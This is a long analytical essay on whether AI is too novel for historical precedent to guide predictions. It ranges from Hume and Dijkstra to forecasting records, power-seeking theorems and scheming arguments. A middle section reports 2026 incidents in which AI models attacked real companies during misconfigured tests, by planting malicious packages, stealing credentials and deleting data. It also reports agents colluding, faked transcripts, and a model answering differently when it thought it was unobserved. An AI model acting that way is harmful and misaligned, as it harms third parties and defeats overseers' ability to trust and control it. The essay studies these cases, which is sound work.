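Several analogies can fail together if they share a flaw, and some people think that every analogy about advanced AI shares one. AI is so unlike anything before it, they say, that past cases cannot tell us about it. This radical novelty objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI differs from every earlier case in some fundamental respect.
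2. If something differs from every earlier case in a fundamental respect, no earlier case supports any conclusion about it.
3. Therefore no earlier case supports any conclusion about advanced AI.

If the objection that AI is too new for any precedent succeeds, it undercuts every analogy about AI and leaves each listener with the view she held before hearing any of them. Someone who concludes that AI must be dangerous because it is so new, or harmless because no machine has ever taken over a country, has added a premise that the objection does not supply.

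### The only universe we know

In Hume's *Dialogues*, Philo also uses an early version of this objection against Cleanthes's argument for a designer. He says we learn what causes what by repeatedly seeing two kinds of thing together, as we do with houses and builders. But the universe is "single, individual, without parallel", and nobody has watched other worlds begin.

Cleanthes replies that a quibbler could raise the same objection to Copernicus, by asking whether he had seen other earths move. Philo interrupts to say that we do have other earths, since the Moon turns about its centre and Venus and the other planets go round the sun. His answer concedes that the Earth seemed one of a kind only until astronomers described it as a planet, which gave them several others to compare it with.

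Earlier in the book, Hume has Cleanthes complain that sceptics dismiss arguments about God because the subject is too remote. In science, the same sceptics judge each argument on its evidence. Light and the planets are remote from daily life, yet the science of Hume's day explained them better than it explained how food nourishes the body. So a subject can seem strange and still be one that people can learn a lot about.

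In *The Argument from Design*, the philosopher Richard Swinburne (1968) thought Philo's principle was plainly wrong. He pointed out that cosmologists reach well-tested conclusions about the universe as a whole, and anthropologists about the origin of the human race, the only one we know of. In his view, Philo forgot that "uniqueness is relative to description", meaning that everything is unique under some descriptions but not others. The universe is the only universe, but it is also, like the solar system, a number of bodies spread through empty space.

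Swinburne also describes how a comparison can fail by degrees. Physicists inferred from the pressure of gases that they consist of particles rather like billiard balls, only much smaller, and from the behaviour of light that it travels through an elastic solid, the aether. But light behaved so unlike waves in ordinary solids that they had to give the aether one peculiar property after another, and the argument for it became very weak. Someone who compares an AI system with an employee may have to add that this employee can work in a thousand places at once, has no career to protect and might be retrained overnight. Each addition that affects her conclusion weakens the comparison as a guide to it, so she doesn't need a separate rule for deciding when AI is too new.

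### Dijkstra's blank mind

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the objection its modern form in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988). He accepted that metaphors and analogies work reasonably well while things change slowly, but argued that they mislead after a sharp break, which he called a radical novelty. He advised approaching the new thing "with a blank mind" and refusing to link it with anything familiar, as if learning a foreign language that cannot be translated into one's own. He thought that reasoning by analogy was rampant in the Middle Ages and helped explain their intellectual stagnation.

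Dijkstra's examples are better than his advice. People test a hammer on the smallest and largest nails and, if it works on both, trust it with the sizes in between, which is sensible because a hammer's behaviour changes gradually with the size of the nail. Changing a single bit in a computer program can change its behaviour completely, so a program that works at both ends of a range may still fail in the middle. Dijkstra also tells of an oil company that believed its Pascal programs did not last as long as its Fortran programs because nobody maintained Pascal, although programs do not wear out as cars do.

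In both examples, Dijkstra finds a feature that the familiar inference depends on and shows that programs lack it. These are ordinary critical differences, and someone with a blank mind could not have found them, because finding them requires knowing why the test works for hammers. The hammer lesson also does not apply to everything that runs on a computer. A slight change to one weight in a neural network usually changes its output only slightly, and gradient descent depends on this.

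The mathematician Herbert Robbins ruled out any leap in mathematical ability, arguing that the human mind has not changed in five thousand years and that nobody will ever run 100 metres in five seconds. Dijkstra answered that there are much faster ways to travel than running, and he was right about mathematics. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, calls perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Robbins's precedent failed because it rested on the limits of the human brain, which machines do not share.

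Dijkstra accused Robbins of protecting mathematics from change by refusing to call anything else "doing mathematics". Yet in the same talk he called automatic programming "a contradiction in terms", because he used "programming" only for what people do. Claude now writes most of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. Dijkstra's definition is still consistent, but it did not help anyone predict this.

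### New as an agent, ordinary as a product

Advanced AI differs from every earlier case, but so do many other things. Dijkstra's own examples of radical novelties in technology were the atom bomb and the contraceptive pill. No earlier weapon could destroy a city in a moment, but the bomb was also a military secret, and foreign spies stole it as they had stolen others. The pill gave women a new kind of control over having children, but it was also a drug, and like many drugs it had rare side effects, including blood clots, that doctors noticed only after many people had taken it. A doctor who refused to compare the pill with any earlier medicine would have had less reason to look for side effects.

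Whether AI is too new for a precedent therefore depends on the question.

| Question | What AI is, for this purpose | Earlier cases |
|---|---|---|
| How soon will most firms use it well? | A product that firms must buy and reorganise around | Electricity, computers, the internet |
| Will governments act on early warnings? | A hazard made by a profitable industry | Many, including tobacco and leaded petrol |
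| Will training instil unintended aims? | A learner shaped by its scores | A few, all imperfect, such as natural selection and school pupils |
| Can people control systems that outthink all of them? | An agent more capable than any person | None in which humanity was the less capable side |

People can't always consider AI as a product separately from AI as an agent. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity, partly because their owners had to rebuild them around electric motors. An AI agent that could plan and carry out a firm's reorganisation might remove much of that delay. Electricity would then be a worse guide to AI as a product because AI is also a new kind of agent.

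The premise that earlier cases support no conclusions about something fundamentally new is false, because the examples of the spies and the side effects contradict it. A defender can narrow the premise to conclusions that depend on what is new. The narrower premise is correct, but it is just the rule for critical differences, and anyone who uses it has to show that a given conclusion depends on the new feature.

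A modest version of the objection is right, because the newer something is, the more likely it is to have critical differences that nobody has noticed. Suppose the listener whose *r* is 0.6 thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that some unnoticed feature of AI training stops the mechanism behind human drives from working. Her *r* falls to 0.45 and, with her other figures unchanged, her probability of unintended goals falls from 0.56 to 0.47. For someone with a baseline of 0.5, it falls only from 0.68 to about 0.64. Novelty of this sort moves people part of the way towards their baselines, and it should make them less confident in any precedent, including the one they favour.

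### An objection that both sides use

People on both sides of the debate about AI's risks raise this objection against precedents that count against their view. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments about those risks from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast. On jobs, optimists argued that new jobs have historically made up for those that machines destroyed, and some pessimists answered that this pattern will not repeat because AI can automate thinking itself. When the researchers traced the disagreements to their roots, forecasts accounted for 48 per cent and present facts for under 8 per cent. The two sides mostly agree about what AI does now but disagree about whether the past is a guide to what it will do next.

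The roles are partly reversed in the debate about human extinction. Several optimists reject the comparison with living things, saying that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to harm people because it was engineered and did not evolve. But the optimist Yann LeCun also appeals to history, saying that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled permanently, answers that extinction leaves no second chance. This is a good answer, because people can develop a countermeasure to an attack only if they survive it.

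Yampolskiy uses precedents too. He compares guaranteeing AI safety to writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century, which sounds hopeless only because of what people know about ordinary software. He can consistently reject LeCun's precedent and keep his own because he explained why LeCun's depends on surviving the first failure. If he had said only that AI is too new for history to matter, he would have had to give up the software comparison too.

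Some critics object to both kinds of comparison. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, says that panic about rogue machine minds and utopian hype both trap people in "broken metaphors" that distort law and policy. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes the belief that AI is unprecedented as a map that has shaped investment and government policy, and asks what follows if the map is wrong. These are reasons to examine the language people use, but to show that a particular comparison is broken, a critic still has to say which inference it gets wrong.

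### "But AI is different"

The 2026 essay *But AI is Different* is the fullest attack on dismissing reassuring precedents because AI is new. It opens with three exchanges. In the first, one person argues that people can control AI because they have controlled coerced populations for millennia, and another replies that slaves had human goals and limited power. In the second, the claim is that neither humans nor chimpanzees single-mindedly pursue one objective, and the reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way to. In the third, the claim is that AI shows no sign of rapidly improving itself because the supply of computing power limits progress, and the reply is that a smarter system will get round the limit.

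The essay identifies three moves in these replies. The first is to reject every reference class, since no past sample contains a superintelligence. The second is to assume that enough intelligence can overcome any obstacle. The third is to name new differences whenever they are needed, which is easy because nobody has specified the future system in much detail. Believers can therefore dismiss any historical evidence, and present systems never refute their scenarios. According to the essay, well-informed people who share the same facts put the risk at anything from 1 to 50 per cent because their estimates depend on a premise that no observation can change.

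This complaint is fair when applied to replies that rely on "enough intelligence", since they could be used against any obstacle. It is less fair to the reply about slaves, which identifies a difference and, in effect, a mechanism. Masters kept control largely because they had the weapons and the organisation. An AI system more capable than its overseers would upset that balance, but a present-day chatbot would not. The reply therefore counts against only one precedent, and only for one kind of system.

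The premise is also easier to test than the essay implies, as its own third example shows. According to an assessment by the research organisation METR, which Williams cites, Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and most of the current acceleration is probably due to AI. This is a sign of the feedback described as missing in the essay, though it is not a runaway loop. If the rate had stayed flat while AI took over more of the research, believers in a rapid loop would have had to explain why.

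The essay then argues that we cannot trust predictions about an unprecedented system when historians still disagree about past events with full archives, such as what ended slavery. But forecasting is sometimes easier than explaining. Economists dispute how much the internet added to output, but in 1998 it was not hard to foresee that many more people would use it. The example also weakens the essay's own case. If nobody knows what ended slavery, nobody fully knows what had kept it going, and it is harder to say whether the same thing would keep AI systems under control.

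One of the two readers who replied at length introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent called Luci. It said that the argument applies equally to people who confidently place AI in a reference class, because putting an unprecedented system into a class is as uncertain as taking it out. Luci concluded that this leaves wide uncertainty, which is a reason for caution when the possible outcomes include disaster. Luci is right that the uncertainty applies both ways, but the step to caution also assumes that being too cautious does less harm than being too relaxed, which some people deny.

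The other reader thought that the history of technology is a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy but a bad guide to whether AI will automate all mental work. Television and telephones did not automate it, but nobody could have explained how they would, whereas there is a fairly clear account of how AI might. On questions such as how likely humanity is to lose control of AI, this reader saw no good alternative to conceptual reasoning and advised humility about it. The reader made the value of precedent depend on the question, which seems the right way to handle the essay's complaint.

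### Is AI a normal technology?

The best-developed case for relying on precedent is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal, and they reject the picture of AI as "akin to a separate species". Laboratories may invent new methods quickly, but companies must turn these into products, and people and organisations must then adopt them and change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, as it did with earlier general-purpose technologies.

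In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) base their argument on a mechanism as well as resemblance. They explain that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it. Many of the limits on its power lie outside AI systems, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. A critic can look for differences that affect this mechanism.

Narayanan and Kapoor also limit how far their own precedents reach. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they say, it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They likewise don't claim to know what comes after the world they describe. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI systems improving themselves. He added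 that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. The resulting models would be capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's calculations about what AI can't do irrelevant. This is an appeal to novelty, but unlike "AI is different," it can turn out to be wrong, because the group specifies a mechanism and a time frame. The two sides now largely agree that precedent would be a worse guide after such a loop. They disagree about whether one is coming and how many outside limits it would leave in place.

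Part of the dispute is over the word "normal". The post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* observes that Narayanan seems to expect systems that can eventually replace people in much of what they do, and objects that "normal" is the wrong word for that. Watters (2026), a critic of AI in education, titled a talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, which suggests that someone can also dislike the word without expecting superintelligence. According to theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI will be able to do everything people can do, only better. If it will, theahura thinks it almost tautological that no jobs will remain. But people could still have a comparative advantage in some work, though perhaps at wages too low to live on. Another critique, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly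 because people would like it to be true. Even if so, that has no bearing on whether the precedent holds.

The record so far partly supports both sides. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on AI 2027, wrote a scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that those about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. AI companions and their harms surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people had predicted did not happen. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this normal, because cars and social media also had social effects that nobody could have predicted from the technology alone. They draw on past technologies to recommend building institutions that can react to surprises, and following that advice doesn't require knowing which precedent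 is closest.

### What the forecasters missed

Forecasts from the past few years are a partial test of how well precedent works. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months usually took six to 18.

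| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
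| AI solves an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Not yet (most forecasters) | Not yet |

Superforecasters made a similar mistake in a 2022 tournament that Williams describes. They gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July of that year.

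Todd's comparison does not show that relying on precedent misled these forecasters, because he sorted them by who they were and not by how they reasoned. He describes two mistakes of his own. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or fall back to the earlier rate, and his forecasts were often halfway between the two. Both rates were precedents from AI's own past, and he gave the older one too much weight. He also failed to see that on the curve these scores follow, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved. Someone who believed that AI had no precedents could not have used the recent trend.

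The worst miss was in mathematics, where Todd himself gave AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. The human record gave little reason to expect a solution soon, since by the end of 2024 mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems announced in 2000. But that pace depended on how many able mathematicians there were and how fast they worked, and AI changed both, so the difference was critical, as it was for Robbins's runners.

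Forecasters who expected little economic change did well. Todd had also written that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", and so far it has. Rising AI revenue doesn't contradict this, because a firm can pay for AI long before it reorganises its work. The same forecasters could therefore be right about jobs despite being badly wrong about test scores.

Other evidence suggests that forecasters did not always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. Forecasts for a test of research engineering were also about right, but the median was 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and 12.6 points too low on a test of computer use. These respondents were forecasting only to the end of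 2025, which left less room for error than Todd's longer forecasts did.

Todd's misses are also less independent than they look in a list. Better models raise mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue, so one mistake about the speed of progress would account for most of the rows in the table. Eighteen months is also a single period, and a group that always predicts fast progress will look wise whenever progress is fast. Company leaders had also seen models that the public had not.

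Williams also treats precedent as a starting probability that evidence can change. He thinks people should begin by doubting that AI will transform the world within a few years, since extraordinary things seldom happen. Suppose someone starts at 1 per cent and then finds evidence that is 20 times as likely if the prediction is true as if it is false. Her probability rises to about 17 per cent, which is still low but far too high to ignore. Williams adds that the best sceptical arguments dispute how fast and how far AI will change things, but not the direction of change.

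## What can be argued about AI without precedents

Someone who fully accepts the radical novelty objection will stop citing evolution, electricity, the atom bomb or human staff in predictions about advanced AI. She can still ask what almost any agent with goals would need, count the goals that training might produce, study existing AI systems, or choose a probability meant to express ignorance. If she trusts none of these, she can look for a way to make decisions without probabilities. Some of these methods rely on precedent more than they seem to.

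### What almost any goal requires

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would share some intermediate ones, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. A robot can't fetch coffee if it has been shut down, and money, information and computing power help with most projects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this tendency instrumental convergence.

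Critics often suspect that the idea of power-seeking AI projects human ambition onto machines, since evolution gave people a desire for power and AI systems did not evolve. Carlsmith answers in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that his reasoning is based on the usefulness of power for achieving objectives, not on an analogy with humans. Power would be useful even if no human had ever wanted it, so the difference in origins is not critical to his argument.

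Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea into theorems. They describe an agent's world as a set of states, such as the rooms of a building. The agent's actions move it between states, and it gets a reward for being in each one. One state can represent shutdown, which the agent can never leave. An optimal policy is a way of acting that gets as much reward as possible. The power of a state is how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible rewards. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move for good to a second state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

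"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" includes a result about shutdown for agents that maximize their average reward in the long run. Suppose such an agent can end up in shutdown or in any of three rooms, and these four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of the 24 possible orders. In the other 18, the agent does best to avoid shutdown. The imbalance is far greater in the video game Pac-Man, where a wrong turn can lead to the single state "game over" while other turns leave thousands of possible endings.

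The proof uses no precedent, but applying it to real systems requires an assumption about which goals they are likely to have. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, and that designers try to choose good rewards. Later work mostly deals with the first problem. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) found the same tendency in many kinds of decision-maker, including some far from optimal, as long as changing a setting can point them at a different target. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considered an agent that has learned one of the goals consistent with its training and must choose, in a new situation, whether to shut down. It proved, under some simplifying assumptions, that the agent will probably avoid shutting down. These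 results weaken the objection that trained systems are not optimal, but it is harder to say how likely training is to produce each possible goal.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usefulness of power to an AI system does not show that the system will seek it, still less that it will seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He also denies that the number of bad goals matters. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might have preferred does not make it any likelier that he would have grown up to be a criminal.

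Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can wander through but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most rewards favour going there. Unless adding harmless states is an easy way to make AI safe, the number of states must be a poor guide to behaviour. This is a good objection to the theorems, but it does less damage to Carlsmith's informal argument, because a system that wants to cure a disease cannot do so in Dreamland. Turner later wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours to proving theorems of this kind.

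Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two sides. He represents ignorance of an agent's aims by assigning its preferences at random, and finds that the agent will tend to choose the more powerful of two options when one clearly is more powerful. Often neither is, and then nobody can predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's preferences. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4 and leaves the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one should choose A, which rules out the bad outcome. An agent that wants only one of the ten should choose B, which gives it a 1/4 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/9.

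Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would serve almost any aim. Even these agents might not seek it if their prospects were already good or if trying would mean giving up a lot. In a world of many competing agents, like the present one, he thinks instrumental convergence may predict fairly little.

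### Counting the possible goals

Some people estimate which goals an AI is likely to have by counting the possible ones. Carlsmith's report on scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to gain power later, includes such an argument. A model that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well, whereas nearly any long-term goal gives a schemer a reason to do so. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, so training should produce a schemer, other things being equal.

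Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parallel argument that reaches a false conclusion. Researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. A vast number of functions give the right answer for all 992, and nearly all of them are wrong about most of the rest. By the same counting reasoning, the network should have memorised its examples and learned nothing about addition, but networks trained in this way do generalise to new sums. Bad solutions were also within reach. Other researchers deliberately produced networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new examples, with weights often close to those that ordinary training finds.

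Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how people divide up the possibilities. Suppose a list has ten goals that would make a model scheme and one entry for "wants to help its users". Counting the entries gives a 10 in 11 probability of scheming. If someone splits the last entry into ten kinds of helpfulness, the probability falls to one half, although nothing about the model has changed.

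This undercuts the counting argument but does not show that scheming is unlikely. It also relies on precedent, because the evidence that gradient descent does not pick solutions at random comes from networks already trained. That precedent does not fully cover the choice between goals. Memorisation shows up as soon as testers try new examples, but two goals that produce the same behaviour in training and in testing may both be genuine patterns. In one experiment, an agent that learned to open chests with keys also learned to pursue the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

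Thorstad thinks language models are much less prone to such mistakes, since any of them can explain why hoarding keys is pointless. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. However, a model's answers are weak evidence of how it will act. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about an attack it had made during a security test, the model sometimes acknowledged that its actions might have real-world consequences, but its answers were inconsistent. It admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

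A better count would measure what share of a network's possible weight settings leads to each kind of behaviour. Nobody can yet do this for a future model. Carlsmith himself prefers the looser argument that scheming deserves substantial weight as a possibility because there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer. That is a fair reason to test models for scheming, but it does not establish how likely scheming is.

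### Evidence from the 2026 break-ins

Researchers can study existing models instead of guessing their goals from first principles. Some of the most useful evidence from 2026 came from security tests that went wrong. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which a test asked a Claude model to break into a fictional computer and find hidden information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

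| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, then used login details from one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
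| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after it was unable to abandon its task |

These cases bear on instrumental convergence. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried to use login details for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. Omohundro's argument would predict this, because money was useful even though it had nothing to do with the exercise. But the early Opus 4.6 had tried to end its task, which is closer to choosing shutdown than to avoiding it. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise.

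In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the simulation. By September, it no longer took Mythos 5's statements to that effect at face value. Its researchers had restarted the model from various points in the incident after changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but they did not meaningfully change what it did until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped.

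Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's early remark that only the most recent model had recognised a real target and stopped unprompted, along with a warning against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. The warning was wise, because when researchers later reran that model, a research model, from points in the incident, it usually carried on attacking.

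Using these incidents to predict how next year's models will behave is still arguing by analogy, with Mythos 5 as the source and a later model as the target. The source is much closer than evolution or a human employee, because successive models share much of their design and training. But the carry-over probability can still drop quickly. In a simulated replica of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for its successors Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The successors did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the figures to the real world. Anthropic's tests before release had also shown no sign of misconduct this serious.

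The Claude models each acted alone, so someone who generalised from them would have missed the possibility of agents acting together. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* describes an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack, apparently to find out how a test was scored. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR examined were fake, so investigators cannot always trust the record of what a model did.

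### Extending a measured trend

Trends in AI's abilities offer another way to reason from earlier systems to later ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the best-known measure, the time horizon. METR estimates how long each of a set of mostly software tasks takes a skilled person, has a model attempt them all, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work alone. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

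METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working year is about 50 times as long, or between five and six doublings, so at the current pace models would reach it in about 20 months, in mid-2028. At METR's earlier estimate of a doubling every seven months, they would reach it in early 2030.

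The choice between the two paces affects the forecast date more than measurement errors do. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which changes the forecast date by a little over four months.

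Some problems could affect the trend itself. METR (2026) timed people on only five of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI progresses much more easily from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones, although both are tenfold increases.

The data cannot show when the growth will stop. METR fits an exponential curve because it has seen no slowdown, but it points out that a curve that later levels off also looks exponential early on. People who expect a plateau because most growth eventually slows are relying on precedents from outside AI, while those who expect the doubling to continue are relying on AI's own past. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about an earlier update, predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement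 learning made up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The November figures show no sign of a slowdown yet.

The trend is also better evidence about some kinds of work than others. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If the trend depends on the automatic checks that developers use to train models in coding and mathematics, the lack of such checks is a critical difference when extending the trend to choosing research directions or running a company.

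### A probability for someone who knows nothing

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to turn ignorance into a number. Assume that an event has the same chance *p* of happening every year, and that all values of *p* between 0 and 1 are equally likely to begin with. If the event has not happened in *n* years, the probability that it will happen next year is

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* / ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1 / (*n* + 2)

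where both integrals run from 0 to 1. Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise, but added that anyone who understood astronomy should be far more confident than the rule suggests.

Laplace's rule of succession gives an event that has not happened in *n* years a probability of 1 / (*n* + 2) of happening in the next year, and 10 / (*n* + 11) of happening within ten years. The rule can be applied to the arrival of an AI system that can do every job a person can. If the count starts in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, 70 years have passed without such a system. The probability is then 1/72, or about 1.4 per cent, for next year and 12 per cent within ten years. If the count starts in 2012, when a deep neural network won a major image-recognition contest, 14 years have passed, and the probabilities are 1/16, or about 6 per cent, and 40 per cent.

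The rule gives no reason to prefer either date. Starting in 1956 means treating the hand-written programs of the 1960s and today's language models as attempts at the same thing, while starting in 2012 means counting only deep learning. Either choice is a choice of reference class, which the rule was meant to make unnecessary. Counting in months instead of years raises the figure for a 2012 start only from 6.3 to 6.6 per cent. Counting research effort rather than time could change it much more. If next year's effort were equal to a quarter of all the effort so far, the rule would give about 20 per cent.

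Laplace's rule is still a useful check on overconfidence. Someone who gives an unprecedented event a one in 10,000 chance of happening next year needs a better reason than the fact that it has never happened, unless she counts the years from long before computers existed.

### Deciding without probabilities

Under deep uncertainty, when people cannot agree on probabilities, they can use decision rules that don't require them. Maximin chooses the option with the best worst case. Minimax regret compares each option with the best choice in each possible circumstance, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

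| Policy | The model is safe | The model is dangerous | A careless rival gets ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release it at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Release it in stages | 7 | −2 | −9 |
| Ban it | 0 | 0 | −10 |

If the model's safety is the only uncertainty, the third column of scores does not apply. Maximin then leads to a ban, because a ban never scores below 0. Minimax regret leads to releasing the model in stages, because that scores at most 3 below the best choice, while either of the other policies could score 10 below it.

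Adding the rival changes both recommendations. Maximin now favours release in stages, because its worst score is −9 and the other options each have a worst score of −10. Minimax regret now favours immediate release, which has a largest shortfall of 10, compared with 11 for release in stages and 12 for a ban. Someone has to decide whether to include the rival, and much of the case for including it is that states and companies have raced one another before.

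Keeping options open is more modest advice. A company that holds back a model's weights can publish them later, but it cannot recall them once thousands of people have downloaded them. If it expects to learn something important in the meantime, waiting has a benefit that is missed by comparing only publishing now with never publishing. Tarsney cites a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good that free information never lowers what a rational agent can expect to achieve. But waiting is rarely free. Patients may die before the model helps to find a treatment, and a rival may publish first. Every policy then closes some options, and which one leaves the most valuable options open depends on what people want, as with Tarsney's agents.

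These rules also require a judgment about which outcomes are possible. Someone can always imagine one disaster that would follow from approving a model and another from rejecting it. Evidence about which disasters belong in the table comes from theory, from experience with AI, or from the history that the novelty objection excludes.

### The conclusions that survive

A person who rejects all precedents, including existing AI systems, can still conclude that a capable system with a long-term goal and few scruples would have a reason to take control if it could do so with little effort or risk. That is enough to justify checking a system's goals before giving it such an opportunity. But it does not show how likely training is to produce that kind of system, so she can neither forecast a catastrophe nor dismiss one.

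Someone who excludes comparisons only with things outside AI can say much more. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Conclusion | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Models will keep improving next year at tasks a computer can check | METR's trend | Strong |
| Some of next year's models will break rules to finish a task | Incidents at more than one company, and simulated replicas | Fairly strong |
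| Models will complete year-long software tasks by 2030 | The same trend, extended for more than three years | Moderate |
| Models will match people at work that needs judgement by 2030 | The trend in tasks of a different kind | Weak |
| Training will usually produce schemers | Counting possible goals | Very weak |

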